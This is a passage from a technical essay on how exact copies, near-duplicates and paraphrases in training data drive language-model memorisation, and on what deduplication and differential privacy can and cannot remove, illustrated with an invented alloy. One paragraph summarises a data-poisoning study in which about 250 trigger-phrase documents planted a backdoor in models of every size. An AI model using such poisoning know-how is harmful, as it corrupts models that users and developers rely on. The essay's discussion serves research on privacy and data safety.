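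Most of the questions in TriviaQA, the general-knowledge set on which VaultGemma scored 11%, had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile. These counts overstate how many documents state the answer. Kandpal and colleagues checked one relevant document by hand for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of what was needed. At that rate, about 330 of every 1,000 relevant documents would give the answer.

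The counts are also too low, because the software misses many indirect references. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that a text may call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". To catch such references, they labelled all of English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. Their index retrieved relevant passages better than string search did for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the comparison. Its precision stayed above 97% as it returned more passages, while string search's fell as low as 27%. But labelling those 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end graphics processors five days. At that rate, the same processors would take about 50 years to label a 13-trillion-token corpus like VaultGemma's.

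Neither method would count the halvorite pages correctly. A melting point is a quantity, and entity databases have no entry for 1,347 °C that a linker could match. Someone could retrieve every page that mentions the alloy and have a language model check whether each one gives or implies the figure. That might work for one fact at a time, but it would need a complete list of pages about halvorite, including those that never name it.

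Many hazardous facts are also quantities, conditions or steps in a procedure, and no public count appears to exist for any of them. Some developers have published the share of documents that their hazard filters flag, but that share covers a whole topic and doesn't show how many documents contain a particular fact. The trivia counts are a poor substitute because people write trivia questions about widely covered subjects, and a specialised technical detail could be much rarer.

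If someone counted how often a hazardous fact appears in a public corpus, the count would also indicate roughly how common the fact is in private ones. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same trivia questions across their five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is common in one collection of web text is nearly always common in the others, even though different groups built them in different ways.

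### What the training pipeline adds

The number of pages on the web is only a starting point, because developers often repeat or rewrite their data before and during training.

Repeated passes over the data matter least for the guarantee, because the accounting for DP-SGD covers every step in which a record may take part. If training goes through the corpus four times, the per-record ε already includes all four passes. But copies that the pipeline makes while preparing the data, such as VaultGemma's repeated draws, count as separate records.

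Synthetic rephrasing is a newer way that facts get repeated in training data. A developer has a language model rewrite web pages, for example as encyclopedia articles or as questions and answers, and trains on both the rewrites and the originals. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, released in December 2024, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which language models generated 1.9 trillion from web pages. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had rephrased text in a similar way for its Kimi K2 model, but had not rephrased any collection more than twice.

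When a developer rephrases a web page, the result is several records that state the same facts in different words. A request to delete the original page will miss these records unless the developer logged which page each one came from. Searching for the page's wording won't help much, because the rephrasing changed it. With a good log, though, these records are easier to find than paraphrases written by other people.

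### How memorisation rises with exact repetition

Early estimates of what each copy adds came from models that others had already trained. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that the share of passages a model could complete word for word grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each tenfold increase in copies raised the share by a similar amount. In the same year, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that if a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. The two results are compatible because the first measures the share of passages a model can complete, while the second measures how often models generate a given passage.

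The effect of repetition is hard to isolate in such studies because heavily repeated passages are unusual in other ways. A software licence, for example, may be easy to complete because it is formulaic as well as common. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by choosing at random which texts to repeat. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting these texts, they removed 7,540 documents that already contained matching text. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

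One of their tests compares how well the model predicts a text they inserted with how well it predicts a similar text they did not insert. The table shows how often the inserted text is the more predictable one in a randomly chosen pair, where guessing would give 0.50. All figures are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
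|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On this test, the trace grows from hardly any at one copy to unmistakable at 256 copies. The number of copies at which it rises depends on the model and the text. On book passages, the larger model reached 0.73 with about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one.

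How much each copy adds also depends on the test. With 100 billion tokens of training data, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better after four copies, but word-for-word completion only began to improve at 16. At 16 copies, the model could supply a missing detail from a biography nearly every time if the prompt contained most of the rest, but it did far worse when given only the person's name. On some sets of test questions, one copy was enough to raise its accuracy. Whether a group of 16 records matters therefore depends on what the person asking already has.

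None of these models trained with differential privacy. The noise in DP-SGD would shift the whole curve towards higher numbers of copies.

### Number of copies or share of the corpus

In nearly all of Wei and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the same number of copies when it had trained on 500 billion tokens than when it had trained on 100 billion. They recommend diluting sensitive text in more data as well as removing duplicates.

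The timing of the copies mattered too. In experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, when all the copies were inserted in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memory of the texts when tested, because it had forgotten them over the remaining three quarters. When they were all inserted in the last quarter, the model remembered more than if they had been spread throughout training. Timing therefore gives developers some control over texts they can identify beforehand. It is less useful for a fact on unidentified pages, which will normally turn up at every stage of training.

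Research on data poisoning suggests that the absolute number of documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

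The experiments varied different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding about dilution. Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size on different amounts of data. Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together, as developers usually do. Larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text, so the effects of more data and a larger model may roughly cancel out. A trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else in the data is also easier to learn than a fact, because no other text interferes with it. Still, a developer can't assume that 250 pages about halvorite are harmless just because they are a tiny fraction of the corpus. Group privacy doesn't justify that assumption either, since for a given per-record ε the group bound depends only on the number of records in the group.

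### What a near-duplicate is worth

The figures so far are for exact copies. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of an altered copy by the number of exact copies needed to match it.

They had a language model write 200 test passages of 100 tokens each, and chose about half of them by coin flip to go into the training data. Each chosen passage went in ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens changed, differently each time. The researchers scattered these passages through 100 public-domain books and trained an existing model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, on the result for one further pass. They then tested how well they could tell the original passages that were in the data from those that were not, using the same kind of score as in the table above. They repeated the experiment with 1 to 10 exact copies in place of the altered ones.

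One exact copy gave a score of 0.61 and ten gave 0.96. When the nine other versions each had ten tokens changed, the score was 0.92, which is what about 6.8 exact copies would give. One of those is the original, so the nine altered versions were worth about 5.8 copies together, or 0.65 each. Shilov and colleagues call this number the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ. Formally,

ρ = (ν − 1)/(n − 1),

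where n is the number of versions in the data, including the original, and ν is the number of exact copies that gives the same score. In the terms used earlier, ν is a measured effective group size, though for the memory of one passage and not for the model as a whole.

| Tokens changed, out of 100 | Worth in exact copies, ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
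| 75 | 0.08 |

A near-duplicate with one word in twenty changed therefore adds about 0.8 as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and even a version with half its tokens changed has some effect. The results were similar for Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Across the models, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 with ten tokens changed and from 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 changed. Changing the learning rate or the scoring method also made little difference to ρ, although both affected how much the model memorised overall.

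Inserting random tokens into a passage reduced its effect less than reordering it did. A passage cut into blocks of 20 tokens was worth 0.83 of a copy with one random token between blocks, and 0.70 with ten. When a shuffle reversed the order of 10% of all pairs of tokens, the passage was worth about 0.53 of a copy. Shilov and colleagues call the overall pattern "mosaic memory" because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments.

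Altered copies also made text easier to extract. Even with ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B perfectly completed only 4 of 100 passages from their first 50 tokens, so the researchers measured partial similarity between each completion and the real text on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.06 for one copy, 0.11 with nine altered versions that had ten tokens changed, and 0.18 for ten exact copies.

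### Paraphrases and verbatim memory

Paraphrases added much less to memorization of the original wording than exact copies did. Shilov and colleagues had three language models rewrite the test passages. A paraphrase by Llama 3 8B added 0.13 times as much as an exact copy, one by Mistral 7B 0.21 times and one by GPT-4o 0.34 times. GPT-4o's paraphrases added the most because they stayed closest to the original, keeping an average of 29 of its four-token strings, compared with 16 for Mistral's and 8 for Llama's.

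Preserving the meaning added little beyond this overlap. Versions with 20 tokens replaced by random ones, which made them partly nonsensical, were also worth 0.34. With ten tokens changed, ρ was 0.65 for plausible substitutes and 0.54 for random ones, a smaller difference than changing five more tokens made.

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* finds instead that paraphrases come to act like copies as models grow more capable. Both findings could be right, because the mosaic experiments gave a little extra training to existing models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues say that the balance between wording and meaning may differ for larger models trained from scratch. For a frontier model, the values for paraphrases are better treated as low estimates.

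### How common near-duplicates are

Shilov and colleagues estimated how many near-duplicates real data contains, using 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama. They searched 5% of the dataset for sequences that differ from these by at most 50 single-token insertions, deletions or substitutions, then scaled up the result. On average, each sequence had about 3,000 near-duplicates within 10 changes, in addition to its 1,000 exact copies, and more than 20,000 within 50.

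When the researchers trained a model on near-duplicates found this way, each one within 10 changes had about 0.7 times the effect of an exact copy. At that rate, the 3,000 nearest would add the equivalent of about 2,100 exact copies, more than twice the number of actual exact copies. This is a rough extrapolation, because the experiment used only ten versions of each passage at a time.

The researchers chose these sequences because the sequences occur so often, and don't expect a typical sequence to have many near-duplicates. An earlier version of the study, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), covered all the duplicated sequences in the Pile. Almost 30% had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Studies that relate memorisation to the number of exact copies in existing data therefore overestimate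 how much each copy adds, because uncounted near-duplicates cause some of the memorisation.

A near-duplicate may not state the same fact. One example from SlimPajama is a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that share a template and differ only in the name and a few details. Similarly, a supplier's data sheet for another alloy might match the halvorite sheet except for the name and the melting point. It would strengthen the model's memory of the halvorite sheet's wording without repeating halvorite's melting point. Anyone counting near-duplicates of a hazardous passage would have to check that the hazardous part is the same in each one.

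### Remembering a fact instead of a passage

For answering questions about a fact, varied wording can help more than exact repetition.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies to test the effect of varied wording in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2024). They trained models on the biographies, taught them to answer questions about some of the people, and then asked about the others. When each person had one biography in a fixed wording, the models could reproduce it but answered almost none of the questions correctly. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of the questions correctly.

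Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison in a more realistic setting, with biographies that made up a tiny part of 100 billion tokens of web text. In one version of the training data, each biography was repeated word for word. In the other, they replaced every copy with a different paraphrase and checked that it still contained all the details. With the rest of the biography in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail from a list 100% of the time when trained on exact copies and 89% when trained on paraphrases. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many versions.

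The 1-billion-parameter model, however, could not write out the details at all after training on paraphrases. Paraphrased exam questions also didn't help either model answer the original questions, and both still scored at chance. Varied wording seems to help a model large enough to connect the versions, but these experiments don't show exactly how large that is.

Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K2 suggest that the benefit extends to much larger models. An early version answered about 24% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly after training on the same encyclopedia text ten times, and about 29% after training on ten different rephrasings of it once each. Developers rephrase web pages because models learn facts more efficiently that way, and nothing in the method limits this to harmless facts.

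The number of documents a model needs to learn a fact is less clear. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. The gap is probably not because rare facts make harder questions, since people given a similar question set did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting every relevant document for 100 questions in each range of document counts. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many documents but changed little on those with few, which the original model could rarely answer anyway. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so a complete deletion list for common knowledge can be large.

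These figures are averages over many facts, so they don't give a threshold below which a fact is safe. In later work, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact occurs 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if each occurs 100 times. A model can therefore learn some facts from 100 occurrences each, but fewer than it could from 1,000.

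Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn a fact better from text that names the things involved than from text that refers to them indirectly. A model may therefore learn less from a page that uses only "the alloy" than from one that uses the name "halvorite".

Models can also fail to use what they have memorised when a question puts it differently. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs into the training data that fitted a short description of each user, such as a dancer who can't stand country music, but left out the descriptions. The models memorised the logs, but did little better than chance when asked to pick a user's description from ten candidates. When asked instead which of ten usernames fitted a description, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 34% of the time for logs that occurred 64 times. Because the forum post about the furnace never states the melting point, it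 probably adds less to a model's knowledge of that figure than a page that gives it.

### An effective group size for the halvorite pages

These measurements allow a rough estimate for the 1,000 halvorite pages, though it is only illustrative because the alloy is invented and the weights come from small models and groups of ten. The table shows how many exact copies of the data sheet would have the same effect as these pages on the model's memory of its wording. The estimate assumes that near-duplicates have about one token in twenty changed. Same-fact documents get no weight because their authors never saw the sheet.

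| Pages | Number | Weight per page | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Near-duplicates | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Paraphrases | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Same-fact documents | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All pages | 1,000 | | 820 |

If somebody lists the 600 exact duplicates for deletion, the remaining pages still add about as much as 220 exact copies would. In the Hubble experiments, 64 copies were enough for the larger model to recognise a book passage almost every time, although a corpus of 13 trillion tokens would dilute the copies more.

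No comparable weights exist for knowledge of the melting point itself. If every page that gives or implies the figure counts equally, the effective group size is 1,000, and deleting the 600 duplicates leaves 400. That is a 60% reduction, compared with 73% for the wording. The real difference could be larger, since the remaining pages have the most varied wording.

Now suppose the developer's pipeline draws each page twice and adds one rephrasing of it. The training data then has 3,000 records that contain the figure. A formal guarantee has to apply to all of them, so a per-record ε of 0.1 becomes 300 for the whole group. A request that lists the 600 duplicates covers 1,200 of these records if the developer removes both draws of each page. If nobody logged where the rephrasings came from, the other 1,800 stay in the training data, including 600 that a language model wrote from the listed pages.

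## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

The count of 3,000 records applies if the developer trains on every page the crawlers collect. But developers now routinely remove repeated text before training, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes, because duplicates encourage memorisation and can make a model worse. Deduplication could also strengthen the guarantee for a group without extra noise, since the group bound depends on how many of the group's records remain in the training data. How much it helps depends on what each method counts as a repeat.

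### Cutting out repeated passages

The suffix arrays that researchers use to count strings can also find passages to delete. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, join all the documents into one long sequence and build a suffix array, which lists every suffix of the sequence in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Repeated text appears in neighbouring entries, so a program can find it by comparing each entry with the next. If two neighbours begin with the same 50 tokens or more, the program cuts the shared passage out of one document and keeps the rest of that document.

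"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" counts a passage as repeated only if the matching text is at least 50 tokens long. Repeats of fewer than ten tokens are common in ordinary language. A manual check found no false matches at 25 tokens, and that figure was doubled to be safe. In C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages, 7.18% of all tokens belonged to repeated passages. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times, even though C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. Building the suffix array, the index used to find repeats, took less than 12 hours on one large machine.

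This method handles reposts of the halvorite data sheet well, even if each site adds its own menu and footer. It misses a page that quotes only the sentence "halvorite melts at 1,347 °C", because that sentence is far shorter than 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote the same source. For the same reason, it misses documents whose authors arrived at a fact independently.

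### Matching similar documents

MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, compares whole documents. It treats each document as the set of every sequence of, say, five consecutive words in it. The similarity of two documents, called the Jaccard index, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Calculating this for every pair in a large corpus would take too long, so MinHash estimates it from a short signature of each document.

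A hash function assigns every five-word string a fixed but random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each distinct string in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number in the pair. If the string with that number occurs in both documents, the program keeps the same number for both, and if it occurs in only one, the program keeps different numbers. The two numbers therefore match with probability s, the fraction of the pair's distinct strings that occur in both documents.

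The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b buckets of r numbers each. Two documents match if all r numbers agree in at least one bucket. The chance of a match follows in four steps:

- All r numbers in a given bucket agree with probability s^r.
- At least one of them differs with probability 1 − s^r.
- This happens in all b buckets with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
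- At least one bucket agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The buckets also save time. Sorting puts documents with the same bucket contents together, so the program never has to compare most other pairs. This technique is called locality-sensitive hashing.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) used 14 buckets of 8 numbers to deduplicate FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20. The table shows the chance of a match under each setting.

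| Similarity, s | 14 buckets of 8 | 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | almost 0 |

More hash functions give a sharper cutoff but take more computation, and Penedo and colleagues decided the extra precision wasn't worth it. Lee and colleagues also checked each match with slower, more exact measures of similarity before deleting anything.

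Suppose the halvorite data sheet is 400 words long, so it has 396 five-word strings. A copy that differs by one word in the middle loses five of them, so its similarity to the original is about 0.98 and the filter will almost certainly match the two. But if somebody changes 20 words scattered through the sheet, each change breaks five strings. The versions then share 296 strings out of 496, their similarity is 0.60, and FineWeb's settings match them only about 20% of the time. Adding 600 exact copies of the original to the corpus doesn't raise this chance, because they all have the same signature. So a copy with one word in twenty changed will usually pass the filter, even though it adds nearly as much to a model's memory of the wording as an exact copy does.

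A paraphrase is much less likely to be deleted. "The alloy turns liquid at 1,347 °C" shares no five-word string with "halvorite melts at 1,347 °C". Even a rewrite that kept 30% of the sheet's strings would have a similarity of only 0.18 and a 1 in 76,000 chance of a match. For the forum post about the furnace, the chance is effectively zero.

MinHash can also remove pages that state different facts. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicate airline advertisements in C4 with the same text but different cities. If a supplier's data sheets for 40 alloys share a long template, they may form a single cluster. FineWeb's program would then keep one page at random, which might or might not be the halvorite sheet.

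These calculations assume that the program can compare any two documents, which is often not true of large corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the training of an open language model, reports that its developers first removed identical documents, then split the remaining 12.7 billion into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each shard separately. This left 9.8 billion documents, from which a suffix-array method then removed repeated boilerplate. Because MinHash never compared documents in different shards, 250 near-duplicates scattered at random would leave about 32 copies, one in each shard. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes splitting a crawl into 100 parts because the team lacked the computing power to deduplicate it whole. Smaller collections can be deduplicated whole. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports that the standard program ran out of memory on a corpus of about a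 trillion tokens, but an optimised version could process it with 1.4 terabytes of memory.

### Comparing meanings

Embedding-based methods try to find documents that say the same thing in different words. The best known is SemDeDup, published by Amro Abbas and colleagues in 2023. A neural network converts each document into an embedding, a vector of numbers, so that documents with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. A clustering program then groups the vectors. Within each group, SemDeDup calculates the cosine between each pair of vectors and keeps only one document from any set whose cosines exceed a threshold.

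Grouping the vectors first, then comparing only those in the same group, makes the comparison practical. With a billion documents in 10,000 equal groups, the number of pairs falls from 5 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹³. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using this approach with 10,000 groups to remove about 30% of the data from a set of training videos.

The similarity threshold for deduplication is hard to set. *CuraWeb* reports that existing methods typically use a fixed cosine similarity, such as 0.95, which also removes documents worth keeping. Its own method decides cases between 0.90 and 1.00 by weighted vote, which keeps many technical documents that a fixed threshold would remove. These may well include the kind of pages that contain hazardous details.

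Some evidence suggests that text matching alone misses repetition that affects models. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) examined Python functions whose behavior, but not text, a 32-billion-parameter model had reproduced. On average, the training data searched contained 0.89 near-duplicates of each function's wording, but 83 matches that were similar in meaning and worded differently. For functions the model hadn't reproduced in either way, the average number of these differently worded matches was about 14.

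*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* reports that translations are among the texts that act more like copies in more capable models, even though they share almost no strings with the original. The study also compared the embeddings of 192 million documents from an educational web corpus that had already been deduplicated. In samples of more than about ten million documents, nearest neighbours were much closer than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a corpus written by language models, this began at about a tenth of that size.

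An embedding may put a paraphrase of the whole halvorite sheet close enough to the original for deletion. But an embedding summarises a whole page, and the melting point is often a minor detail, so the forum post will probably end up near other complaints about furnaces. By contrast, a data sheet for an alloy that melts at 1,250 °C could have almost the same embedding as the halvorite sheet, although it states a different fact.

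### What happens to the models

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured how many of the tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
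| After MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| After removing repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut verbatim copying by a factor of ten or more after one pass, without making the models worse at predicting text in general. But it didn't entirely remove the effect of repetition. When given the start of a document that had duplicates in the original C4, models trained on the deduplicated data still copied the continuation more often than they did for unique documents.

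Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the same models on passages grouped by how often they occurred in the original C4. Of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, the model trained without repeated passages could complete 1.2% word for word, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on everything. The benefit disappeared for passages that occurred more than about 100 times. They suspect that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates, partly because there are several valid definitions of a duplicate. A data sheet reposted 600 times would fall in the range where they found no benefit.

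Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. In tests, the 66-billion-parameter version memorised less of the Pile than a 125-million-parameter model trained on the Pile. The two collections also differ in content, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to deduplication.

The Pythia models allow a closer comparison, because their developers trained one set of models on the Pile and another on a deduplicated copy. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) found that the models trained on the deduplicated copy memorised only slightly less. However, those models went through their smaller corpus one and a half times, and this extra repetition may have cancelled some of the benefit.

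Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, found no benefit from deduplication. He took 500 documents from the Pile that contained an email address or telephone number and gave models the text just before it. He counted a leak if any of 32 attempts produced the exact address or number, unless the model also produced it after unrelated text. The ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia leaked 12.8% of the addresses and numbers and the deduplicated one 14.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The deduplicated model's extra half pass over its training data may again explain the result. Another possible explanation is that an email address is only a few tokens long, so it can recur in many documents that no deduplication method would match.

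These tests all measure copied text, so they don't show whether a deduplicated model has learned fewer facts. A model that can't reproduce the sheet word for word could still learn the melting point from the 150 halvorite pages that paraphrase the sheet or state the figure independently.

### Why nobody keeps just one document per fact

In principle, a developer could keep deduplicating until each fact occurred in only one document, and a per-record guarantee would then protect facts as well as documents. One obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. Olmo 3's developers ran MinHash on 12.7 billion documents, which form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Comparing every pair would take about 2,600 years at a billion pairs per second. MinHash avoids nearly all of these comparisons because documents with similar wording produce matching numbers. No comparable shortcut exists for documents that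 share only a single fact, and a language model would have to read them to detect the overlap.

There is also no agreed test for "the same fact". Developers don't even agree on what counts as the same text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) points out that MinHash and another common tool, the Bloom filter, define duplicates differently. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) found that a third method, SimHash, wrongly matched long documents with one another, so the team stopped using it for documents over 6,000 characters. Facts are harder to match than text, because one page might give halvorite's melting point as 1,350 °C, another might give it as 2,457 °F, and a third might only imply it. Most pages also state several facts, so deleting a page because it repeats the melting point could remove the only one that gives the alloy's density.

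Even ordinary deduplication can remove more than a developer wants. Penedo and colleagues started with 96 snapshots of the web, taken over about ten years, and at first removed duplicates across all of them. This reduced the data to 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of it was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. When they deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got a clearly better model.

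To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at one of the oldest snapshots, from which the first approach had removed about 90% of the text. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on what was left, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many snapshots, so removing everything that recurs discards many of them. They also tried milder ways of removing repeats across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, but all of them made the model worse.

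These experiments may underestimate the harm that repetition does in a full training run, because each model trained on at most 350 billion tokens, and a sample that small contains only a few of the copies of any one page. But the results explain why FineWeb's makers deduplicated only within snapshots. A halvorite page that stayed online throughout could therefore appear 96 times in the training data, once per snapshot.

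Developers also want some repetition, because models learn most ordinary facts from many documents. Lee and colleagues warn that answering questions from memory requires memorisation, and Biderman and colleagues note that memorised facts help a model avoid making up false ones. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, restored some repetition after deduplication. It reduced each cluster of near-duplicates to one document, recorded the cluster's original size, and used it to set how often the document was repeated. This improved the resulting models even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. A hazardous page with many copies could be repeated in the same way unless another filter removed it.

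### When deduplication works

Deduplication is most useful for text that is rare apart from word-for-word copies. Suppose somebody leaks an internal manual and 600 sites repost it, but nobody rewrites it or discovers its contents independently. At a per-record ε of 1, the group ε for the reposts is 600, which gives no useful guarantee. If deduplication removes all but one copy and the manual fits in a single record, ε is 1, and training on the manual can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. This is consistent with evidence from ordinary training, where Carlini and colleagues found that the models they studied rarely memorised text that occurred only once.

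The surviving copy still complicates deletion requests. If the owners of the other 599 pages ask for deletion, the developer can truthfully answer that their pages were never in the training data, even though the model learned the manual from the page that stayed. If the owner of that page asks, retraining on the deduplicated data without it removes the manual completely, but removing the page from the original crawl and deduplicating again would put one of the other 599 in its place.

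In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) studies when differential privacy protects a model's user from accidentally copying a copyrighted work. His theorem makes the need for deduplication explicit by requiring a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. The dataset can contain the work itself or, for example, a parody of it, but not both.

The theorem compares the real model with one trained after removing everything that derives from a particular work. Suppose that a careful user of such a model would produce something substantially similar to the missing work, or to any other work absent from the data, with probability at most β. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the data draws on N copyrighted works, the user of the real model copies any copyrighted work with probability at most

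(e^ε·N + 1)β + Nδ.

Because the dataset is golden, removing everything that derives from one work removes at most one record. The per-record limit therefore applies, and the chance of copying that work is at most e^ε·β + δ. The formula adds this bound over all N works, plus one more β to cover works from which nothing in the dataset derives. With ε = 2, δ = 10⁻¹⁰, β = 10⁻⁹ and 10,000 works, the total risk is less than 1 in 10,000.

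If ten items derived from the same work, the proof would need the group bound for ten records, and at ε = 2 the factor for that work would rise from 7.4 to 485 million. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that making one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless". Whether two items share a source can depend on legal judgement and on works outside the dataset. An imperfect dataset still has some value, because the guarantee holds for each work that meets the golden dataset's condition.

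Even a golden dataset would not be enough for hazardous knowledge. Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts, so the dataset could keep all 50 documents that independently state halvorite's melting point. A similar theorem about the melting point would require that at most one record state or imply it.

### The halvorite pages after deduplication

Suppose that text matching works perfectly and reduces the 600 exact duplicates and 250 near-duplicates to one page. An embedding method then removes 91 of the 100 paraphrases but none of the 50 same-fact documents. This leaves 60 of the original 1,000 pages.

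This reduction matters when the guarantee is much stricter than VaultGemma's. At a per-record ε of 0.1, a twentieth of VaultGemma's, and a δ of 10⁻⁶, the bound for 1,000 pages guarantees nothing. For 60 pages, the group ε is 6, and if 1 in 10,000 models would give the melting point by chance, at most about 4% of the models trained on the pages can give it.

At a per-record ε of 1, which is stricter than VaultGemma's, deduplication lowers the group ε from 1,000 to 60. An ε of 60 allows an outcome to become about 10²⁶ times as likely, whereas a factor of 10,000 is enough to turn a 1 in 10,000 chance into a certainty. The group would have to shrink to nine pages before the bound ruled anything out. If the developer ran MinHash in 32 separate shards, about 32 copies of the sheet could survive instead of one, which would raise the total to 91 pages and the group ε to 91.

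## Experiments that delete some copies and leave others

Even after deduplication, a deletion list for the halvorite pages would probably miss some of them. Researchers have tested how models behave when some copies remain, mostly using texts or images whose copies they could control or search for. The clearest tests retrain the model without the deleted data, so anything it can still do must come from the data that was kept.

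### Retraining a language model without its memorised passages

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted these 50-token passages wherever they occurred in the data and trained a model from scratch on the rest.

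The retrained models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages, even though a certificate for this deletion would have ε = 0. The share hardly depended on model size.

This first filter deleted only exact 50-token matches. A copy of the halvorite data sheet with every twentieth token changed never matches the original for 50 tokens in a row, so it would have stayed in the data. Liu and colleagues therefore tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed passage. With the 5-token filter, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages.

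The five-token filter also deleted about 31% of the training data, or roughly 10 billion tokens, although the listed passages total fewer than 8 million tokens. A run of five tokens is often an ordinary phrase, so most of the deleted text was probably unrelated to the passages. The ten-token filter deleted less than 2% of the data.

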